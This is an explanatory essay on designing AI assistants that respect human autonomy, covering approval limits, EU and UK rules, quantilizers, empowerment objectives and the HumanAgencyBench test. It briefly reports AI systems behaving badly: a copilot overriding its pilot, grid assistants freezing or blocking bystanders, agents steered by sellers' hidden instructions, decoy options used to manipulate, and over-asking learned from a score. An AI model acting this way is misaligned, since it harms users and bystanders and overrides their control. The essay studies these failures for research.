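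The assistant could take its questions from communities, which learn over time what is worth asking. Parents, for example, learn to check a holiday cottage for steep stairs. Koralus calls a community's set of questions an inquiry complex, and he wants users to choose which communities their assistant draws on. Because the assistant would be involved in so much of their thinking, he also wants users to own and control it, with strong privacy and a market of competing assistants.

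Endless questions would paralyse people, so Koralus asks only that they respond to relevant questions that come up. For example, someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to wonder whether the people at another table would be better company.

The design's main weakness is that questions can also steer. "Are you sure you want to miss our most popular hotel?" is an ordinary sales technique. Koralus recognises this and requires that the assistant itself seek the truth, but a user can't easily check whether it does. Even an honest assistant could tilt the choice by asking about noise at the harbour but not about the long drive from the farmhouse to the beach. Asking matching questions about every option on the shortlist would partly remedy this, though Koralus accepts that nobody can say definitively which questions are relevant.

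Koralus doesn't test the design. He cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) as an early sign that it is feasible. In that experiment, conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the experimenters had instructed the AI to persuade people, so it was closer to the rhetoric Koralus wants to replace. The tutor in the Turkish school, which gave hints rather than answers, is better evidence for his approach, though it taught algebra, and a decision such as choosing a holiday may not have a right answer as an algebra problem does.

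### Handing back a hard choice

Even good questions may leave someone undecided if neither option is better. Ruth Chang has proposed that AI systems recognise when options are on a par and hand the decision back to a person, who can then commit to one of them. A single score for each option can't represent parity, so such a system would need another way to report that the options differ but neither is better.

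A system might start by checking whether its uncertainty about a person's preferences affects which option comes out best. In the holiday example, suppose the assistant gives flight times a weight of 0.2 and thinks the traveller's weight for price is between 0.3 and 0.5, with the rest going to quiet. The harbour room wins if the weight for price is above about 0.42, and the farmhouse wins if it is below. An assistant that used only its best guess of 0.5 would say the harbour room was better. A more careful one would ask the traveller, because the winner changes within the range it considers plausible.

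That check detects the assistant's uncertainty about her preference, which isn't the same as parity, since she may already know that she prefers the farmhouse. If she says she can't decide, the assistant could use Chang's small-improvement test by asking whether €20 off the farmhouse would settle it. If so, she was probably close to indifferent. If not, the two may be on a par, or she may need to know more about one of them. The assistant could offer more information and then, if she still can't decide, describe what each place offers without recommending either.

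Leaving the choice to her would protect her chance to decide what kind of holidaymaker, or person, she wants to be. It could also keep the assistant's estimate of her preferences more accurate. If she commits to the farmhouse after a hard choice, the assistant could record that the choice was hard and that she committed to it, instead of concluding that she had always cared more about quiet than about money.

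Chang's case for handing back hard choices depends on philosophical argument, but the design doesn't require everyone to accept her idea of parity. Chang thinks parity arises even in choices between toaster ovens, so an assistant that followed her strictly might interrupt people all day. It could instead ask users which kinds of choice they want to make themselves, and make the rest for them, since she allows that people may reasonably drift into one of two options that are on a par.

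Some people don't want to make a hard choice themselves, as the interviews with bereaved French and American parents suggested. That is a reason to offer people the decision without requiring them to make it.

### Limits and approvals

A traveller who doesn't want to make every decision can still control what an agent does by setting its limits in advance. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* compares this to flying with an autopilot. The pilot supervises the system instead of making each correction, and in other automated work people write the rules and review unusual cases. According to the essay, this probably isn't enough for autonomy, because people who only supervise get less practice at deciding.

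For a holiday with a budget of €1,500, the settings might look like this.

| Step | What the agent may do alone | When it has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Compare anything it can find | When an important source is closed to it |
| Lodging | Book up to €700 if she can cancel until 1 June | When the price is higher or the terms are stricter |
| Flights | Hold seats if this is free | Before buying any ticket |
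| Extras, such as parking | Spend up to €30 at a time and €100 in total | Above either limit |
| Messages to the host | Give her arrival time | Before sending anything else |

A limit on the total for extras matters because an agent with only a limit of €30 per purchase could make twenty purchases and spend €600. The agent also needs limits on scope, or it might reasonably use leftover money to buy her a suitcase. But the amount spent is a poor measure of how much harm an action can do. An email to the host is free, but she can't take it back, which may be why the students whose agent emailed a professor cared so much about being asked first.

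An agent can book for a person without committing her if she can cancel the booking. If it books a farmhouse on those terms, she keeps most of the value of having the mountain hut as an option too, as long as the hut still has a room when she decides. She also has to remember the cancellation deadline. An agent that books a refundable room in March and says nothing until July has made the booking irreversible in practice, so it should remind her in May, while she can still cancel.

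Approval protects people only from mistakes they can see. Someone flying to Naples, Italy, might approve "hotel in Naples, €140" without noticing that the hotel is in Naples, Florida. Showing the hotel's address next to her arrival airport would probably prevent this. But even a clear description of one holiday doesn't tell her what else she could have chosen.

For that she needs a shortlist of options that really differ. By Kreps's measure, three nearly identical farmhouses would be worth only about 6.5 to a traveller who may want either the sea or the mountains, whereas one farmhouse and the mountain hut would be worth 8.5. An assistant could take all the holidays that score close to the top, then pick the three that differ most in ways she hasn't mentioned. If it picked from too far down the ranking, the options would be more varied but worse. It might also vary something she doesn't care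 about, such as the colour of the shutters. And a dishonest assistant could use a bad third option as a decoy, as in ChatGPT's guide to selling cars.

Approvals take attention, so more of them aren't always better. A rough way to judge one is

value of asking = (chance of a mistake × loss from the mistake × chance that she notices it) − cost of her attention

Suppose an agent is wrong 3% of the time, its user notices 80% of mistakes when she reads carefully, and she values the attention each approval takes at €1. Asking her about a €900 non-refundable booking is worth 0.03 × 900 × 0.8 − 1 = €20.60. Asking about €12 of parking is worth 0.03 × 12 × 0.8 − 1 = −€0.71, so the agent should pay without asking.

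Unnecessary approval requests also make the necessary ones less useful. If the agent asks thirty times per holiday, she may start approving everything without reading it and notice only 10% of mistakes. Asking her about the €900 booking is then worth only €1.70. The numbers are invented, but the students' ratings fit the general point, since the students cared much less about being asked in the other tasks.

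She could begin with strict limits and relax them as the agent proves reliable. This works better for matters she can check, such as prices and dates, than for taste, because she never sees the holidays the agent rejected. She might also plan an occasional trip herself, to stay in practice and to have something to compare with the agent's choices.

### What the law requires

All of these designs depend on companies choosing to offer them, but the European Union's Digital Services Act makes a few controls over recommender systems compulsory. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what their recommenders show, why some factors count more than others, and how users can change them. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily where the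 ranking appears.

Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's preferences or behaviour. On a very large booking site, the traveller could therefore turn off a ranking based on five summers of seaside holidays, and might then see mountain holidays again.

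Neither article requires much of platforms. Article 27 doesn't oblige them to offer a choice of rankings, and few people read the terms and conditions where the main factors are explained. A traveller who does read them won't learn that a rule about minimum reviews excluded the guesthouse she would have loved. Article 38 doesn't require the version without profiling to be the default or to be good. A ranking by popularity or by the fees that hotels pay could qualify, since neither needs her personal data.

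The Twitter study suggests that switching may spare people some political anger but leave them with a feed they like slightly less overall. A person's choice of feed also has to stay in place. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop switching Facebook and Instagram users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one.

These rules fit social media and marketplaces better than personal assistants. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and spreads it to the public, so an assistant that gives one traveller a private shortlist may fall outside Article 27. An assistant that searches the web might count as a search engine, but Article 38 would apply only if it had enough users.

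Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has instead explained how existing consumer law applies to agents. Its March guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), is for businesses that use agents to answer queries, process refunds, recommend products or manage marketing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a business is responsible for what its agent does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. For example, a hotel can't blame its software supplier if its agent promises a refund that the hotel doesn't give.

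The CMA's guidance on AI agents asks businesses to consider telling customers that they are dealing with AI if they might otherwise be misled. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains that the guidance isn't legally binding in itself, but shows what the CMA expects when it enforces the law. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their annual global turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

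Besides disclosure, the core expectations RPC lists are proper training and testing, continued monitoring and quick correction of problems. These protect customers from agents that mislead them or break the rules, but they don't require an agent to show which options it left out or to offer more than one. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published the same day, observed that most consumer AI had so far supported decisions and left users to act on them. When an agent buys for the user, honest disclosure alone isn't enough, because the agent can describe its choice truthfully and still choose badly for her.

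The European Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the Act gave consumers no new rights in 2026.

A strong version might stop a shop from offering cigarettes every night to someone who is trying to quit, or from wearing down a customer who keeps refusing an upgrade. It would help less with delegates if it covered only tricks that work on people. A traveller whose agent does the shopping never sees the countdown timer or the hidden "no thanks" button, but her agent may respond to a product's position on the page or to instructions a seller has hidden in a description. Rules for delegates would therefore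 have to cover those as well.

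## Designs that change what the system optimises

Approvals and spending limits protect a person only if she notices when something is wrong. Some researchers would rather change the system's objective to protect people who aren't paying attention as well. The objectives they propose are meant to be safer than maximising the estimated score, though each can fail in a different way.

### A random pick from the top 1%

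Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a more cautious alternative to a system that always picks the top-scoring option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, a way of choosing that is safe enough on average. For holidays, this could be the bookings that careful human travel agents have made for similar customers. The quantilizer ranks those bookings by its own score, keeps the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), and picks one at random.

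Suppose one trusted booking in 10,000 is a fraud that costs the customer €1,000. Copying a random booking then has an expected harm of €0.10. At worst, every fraud has a high enough score to be in the top 1%, where 1 booking in 100 would be a fraud, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most €10. An assistant that always took the top booking would lose €1,000 for certain if that booking was a fraud. The general rule is

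expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

because the quantilizer makes any booking at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. The limit covers harms that nobody thought of, which is its main attraction. It assumes that the average harm under the trusted distribution is small, even though nobody has to know which bookings do the harm.

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains that no other strategy offers a better guarantee. If an assistant is more than 100 times as likely as travel agents were to choose some holiday, all the hidden harm might lie in that holiday. The guarantee is most useful when an option can turn out much worse than it looks but not much better. If the possible loss is small, as with a kettle that the buyer can return, taking the top option may be better. If all the scores are nearly the same, copying the travel agents is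 safer and scores almost as well.

The quantilizer's guarantee limits the harm but doesn't ensure a good holiday, and its caution can lead to a worse one. If the million holidays from the earlier model are the trusted distribution and the errors are normal, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets the traveller a holiday worth 1.88 on average, compared with 3.44 from taking the top score. With the heavy-tailed errors, where one error in 100 was larger than 10, the top 1% would consist almost entirely of overrated holidays, so the quantilizer would do little better than a random pick.

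The guarantee also weakens when a system makes several choices. If an assistant quantilizes the flight and the lodging separately, a harmful combination, such as a midnight arrival at a guesthouse that locks its doors at ten, can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. The assistant could instead treat the whole trip as one choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a mathematical essay on sequential decisions, gives a method for this and argues that the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

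The main weakness is that the trusted distribution can change in response to the system. A reader of Carey's essay compared quantilizing to hiring a random teacher from among those whose pupils score above some mark. This works if few teachers inflate their pupils' scores, but many more might do so once they know the rule. Sellers could respond to an assistant in the same way. If frauds rose from 1 in 10,000 listings to 1 in 50, the limit on expected harm would be €2,000. That is more than any fraud costs, so the limit would offer no protection.

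*Quantilization*, an online reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A quantilizer also does not give the traveller any more autonomy, because a holiday picked at random from 10,000 good ones is no more her own choice than the top-ranked one.

### Rewarding the traveller's influence

An assistant could instead try to increase the person's influence over what happens to her. Researchers call this influence empowerment and measure it by mutual information, which is how much knowing her action reduces the uncertainty about a later state:

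influence = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once her action is known

Uncertainty here means entropy, −(sum over possibilities of probability × log₂ probability), measured in bits. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to ask for the sea or the mountains.

| What the assistant books | Uncertainty about the booking | Uncertainty once her request is known | Her influence |
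|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever she asks for | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| What she asks for nine times in ten, otherwise the other | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| The sea, whatever she asks for | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The assistant can raise this number without knowing which place she prefers. The measure also shows the problem with the $250 gift, because the total is always $1,000,000 regardless of the woman's work.

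*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used the idea to train assistants. In the first test, blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and a robot could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. A robot that maximised the person's influence freed them in all 100 trials. A robot that tried to infer the person's goal also always succeeded, and more quickly, when it had only two candidate goals and one was right. But it succeeded in only 55% of trials when the true goal wasn't among its candidates, and in 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. Sometimes it moved a block onto the goal by mistake, and the person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no further clues.

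Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot. The copilot's reward was

reward = reward for the task + weight × the person's influence

The landing rate was 33% when the copilot's reward included influence and 17% when it didn't. Mutual information was too slow to calculate, so the researchers used a rough substitute, how widely the spacecraft's end positions varied after random moves. Participants found the task easier with the copilot rewarded for influence, but their sense of control wasn't significantly higher after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. When the researchers set the weight on influence too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a spacecraft held steady in mid-air can still go anywhere.

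Later work measured the influence people have when they act normally, rather than the most they could have. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, call this effective empowerment and argue that increasing it should help people get what they want. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the person can eventually reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The traveller's goals aren't, because she has no interest in most of the million holidays. A person with settled tastes also has no effective empowerment. If she always asks for the sea, her request carries no information, even if the assistant would have booked the mountains had she asked for them.

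### Finishing the obvious part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models that help people write code. The more predictable a person's next action is, the less influence it can have. If there is a 99% chance that she will ask for the sea, her request carries at most 0.08 bits of information. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

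To find those points, they used a language model to estimate the probability of each stretch of an existing program, and trained the assistant on the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9. Their combined probability is 0.81, so the assistant learns to write them. If the fourth piece has a probability of 0.5, the combined probability falls to 0.41, so the assistant learns to leave it to the programmer.

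In tests where another language model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over more conventionally trained assistants. Of the 18 people who then tried it, 14 preferred it to an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

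The study with people doesn't show that influence was the reason. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions than the other model (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were only about half as long, so people may just have liked being interrupted less. The version people used also had a much looser threshold, about 6%, so it could write code that was far from certain to be what they wanted.

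Predictability is also a poor guide to which decisions a person wants to make herself. A woman may be certain to accept the invitation to her brother's wedding and still want to write the reply herself. Her reply has what Scanlon calls representative value, even though it carries almost no information.

### Influence that helps nobody, or harms someone else

The hovering spacecraft shows a general problem with rewarding influence, because using an option usually means giving up others. An assistant rewarded only for the traveller's influence over her summer might keep every booking open and never let her commit to one. When each action leads reliably to one state, the most influence she can have is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Three dreadful hotels then give her log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the same as three excellent ones. Sen raised the same objection to measuring freedom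 by counting options. The nightly offer of cigarettes would also increase the assistant's reward, because it gives the former smoker another option.

An assistant that increases one person's influence can also reduce another's. Holding ten refundable rooms for the traveller keeps her options open, but nine other people may find their hotel full. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in 400 small grids, each containing a user, an assistant and a bystander. They trained each assistant to serve only the user, then measured how much influence the bystander lost compared with a grid where the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

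| What the assistant could do | Assistant that maximised the user's influence | Assistant that inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one grid, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the game. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so mainly when they were inferring the user's goal, perhaps because they treated the bystander's movements as interference. So a powerful assistant did less damage to others when its objective was based on influence than when it was based on the user's inferred goal.

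Yang and colleagues added the bystander's influence to the objective. This increased the bystander's influence in 52% of 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the mathematics does not determine how much weight each person should get. The simulated bystanders also never changed their behaviour in response, whereas a real guest who kept finding hotels full surely would.

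### Which options are worth having

Unlike a count of reachable states, the capability approach considers whether the options are worth having. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, used it to build a formal model of what it means for an AI system to assist someone. They adapted Sen's notation:

what she does and is = f(her resources; conditions in her society, her own characteristics)

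Here f is the way she uses what she has. Her freedom is the set of all results she could get by choosing different resources and ways of using them. A two-storey house, for instance, gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs, but may stop doing so as she gets older, even though her resources haven't changed.

Suppose two travellers each have €1,500 and receive the same shortlist, which includes a seaside farmhouse up forty steps. One of them uses a wheelchair and has booked city hotels with lifts for ten years. An assistant that works from her past choices may infer that she prefers cities and book another city hotel, and she may be happy with it. In London and Heidari's model, a week by the sea is missing from her set of real opportunities because she uses a wheelchair and the farmhouse has steps. An assistant could add that opportunity by finding a farmhouse with level access. She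 might still choose the city, but her choice would then be better evidence of what she likes.

London and Heidari's model includes an account of why a person chooses as she does, which preference satisfaction leaves out. It requires help to matter for her own plans, so satisfying a trivial wish isn't enough. It also sets a separate minimum for each important area of life, so a large gain in money can't make up for losing the ability to move around safely. They use the model to distinguish assistance from relationships that can look similar, including unjustified paternalism, deception, exploitation and domination.

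Without a single scale, though, the model doesn't give a system one number to maximise. Someone also has to decide which opportunities matter and where the minimums lie, and could easily get this wrong for a particular person. London and Heidari say they don't intend developers to automate compliance with their criteria, and they expect serious difficulties if anyone tries. They offer the model mainly as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. A developer could still use part of it, for instance by having an assistant maximise an ordinary score only among choices that keep the person above each minimum.

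### Changed compared with what?

None of these objectives directly stops a system from changing what people want. A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty for doing so:

objective = enjoyment − weight × difference between her tastes with the system and her tastes under a baseline

The baseline has to represent how her tastes would have developed without the system. If the baseline is just her current tastes, the system is penalised whenever they change, even if they would have changed anyway.

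The video service from the earlier example earns 12 if it shows long films, which leave the viewer's rating of short videos at 5. It earns 14 if it shows short videos, which raise her rating to 9. Suppose that without the service she would have watched clips from her friends, and her rating would have risen to 7. With an invented weight of 0.75, and counting only this taste, the system would choose long films if the baseline is her starting rating of 5, but short videos if the baseline is 7.

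| Baseline | Films for two months | Short videos for two months |
|---|---|---|
| Her present tastes (rating of 5) | 12 − 0.75 × 0 = 12 | 14 − 0.75 × 4 = 11 |
| Her tastes without the service (rating of 7) | 12 − 0.75 × 2 = 10.5 | 14 − 0.75 × 2 = 12.5 |

With the second baseline, the service receives a penalty for showing films, because they kept her from developing a taste she would otherwise have acquired.

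If a person uses the service, nobody can observe the second baseline, which is how her tastes would have developed without it. A company could withhold the service from some people at random and compare them with its users, but this would give an average, not how her own tastes would have developed. If most of their friends use the service, even the people without it will be watching what it promotes, and after a few years it may have influenced everyone's tastes.

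Even perfect data wouldn't settle which baseline is right. Without the service, she might have watched another company's feed, which would also have shaped her tastes, and it isn't obvious why that influence should count as neutral. Yang and colleagues also had to choose a baseline when they measured the bystander's losses. They used an assistant that acted at random, but a grid with no assistant would also have been reasonable and might have given different figures.

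Penalising departures from a baseline can also preserve preferences that a person would be better off without. If a woman has learned to eat last and least, a penalty on changing her preferences discourages the assistant from showing her anything that might lead her to object. It also discourages an assistant from introducing someone to music she would come to love. In their simulations, Micah Carroll and colleagues avoided penalising every change by letting designers define a range of safe ones, but the outcome then depends heavily on the designers' judgement. A penalty on hidden or hard-to-reverse influence would depend less on the baseline, though developers would have to measure how hidden or hard to reverse the influence is.

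### Improving the rules instead of the results

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI could help people without choosing anything for them. He takes the idea from the law, where courts follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict rulings and make their plans and contracts accordingly. On this view, judges aren't there to bring about the best result in every case. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gives people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand and use for their own purposes. He points out that people don't pray to gravity to make an exception for their aeroplanes, because they know that it won't adapt to them.

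For the traveller, this could mean that every lodging has to show its full price, only past guests can review it, and guests can cancel free of charge up to 14 days before they arrive. She would still have to find her own holiday, and could still pick a bad one, but she would know what follows from each choice. Such rules let her learn from her mistakes, unlike the assistant that secretly improves whichever hotel she picks.

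Stable rules are sometimes harsh. A traveller whose child falls ill 13 days before the trip loses her money, whereas an assistant with discretion could have made an exception. One reader of the essay gave a legal example in which a good person drives carelessly and injures a loathsome person who did nothing wrong. The driver has to pay, even if a judge would prefer otherwise.

Another reader worried that rules good enough to improve people's lives might have to be so complicated that following them would be like living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky concedes that modern law already fails his test, because nobody can know all the regulations.

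A powerful AI could still select individual outcomes through its choice of rules. Twenty yes-or-no details in the rules for booking holidays give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of rules. If the AI could predict what every traveller would do under each set, it could pick the set that would send one traveller to a particular farmhouse, much as an assistant picks one holiday from a million. This is harder if the same rules have to apply to everyone for many years, because a rule that steers one person will affect millions of others. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore depends on the AI choosing rules for their general effects, which outsiders would find hard to verify.

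### A test of support for agency

A developer who wants an assistant to support people's agency also needs a way to check whether it does. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they consider supportive. For each behaviour, they used 500 messages that an AI model wrote in the role of a user. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer out of ten by deducting points for specific faults.

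| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
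| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored 62% or more on asking clarifying questions, far above most older models. But on social boundaries, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 90%, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are probably a poor guide to how current assistants behave.

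To check the marking, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the answers. The marks from o3 agreed with the people's average at 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. This suggests that o3 applied the criteria about as well as a typical person would, but it doesn't show that the criteria measure agency.

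Some of the criteria are open to dispute. In the test on important decisions, the typical model lost points because it gave a recommendation, though only after hesitating. Sunstein could reply that a person who has decided to let someone else choose is already exercising her agency. In the learning test, the user asks not to be told the answer, so a model that gives it away has also failed to follow instructions. The test of value manipulation uses odd values, such as a strong preference for palindromes, to keep moral disputes out of the results, but a model that respects such values might still push a traveller towards more expensive hotels.

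Each test also consists of one message and one answer, whereas a person's reliance on an assistant may build up over months. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't follow real users to see whether those with higher-scoring assistants kept more control over their lives, so the scores measure how models answer but provide little evidence of how the answers affect people. They suggest randomised trials to find out what effects these behaviours have.

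Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. An assistant trained to raise them might learn to question the traveller before paying even €12 for parking.
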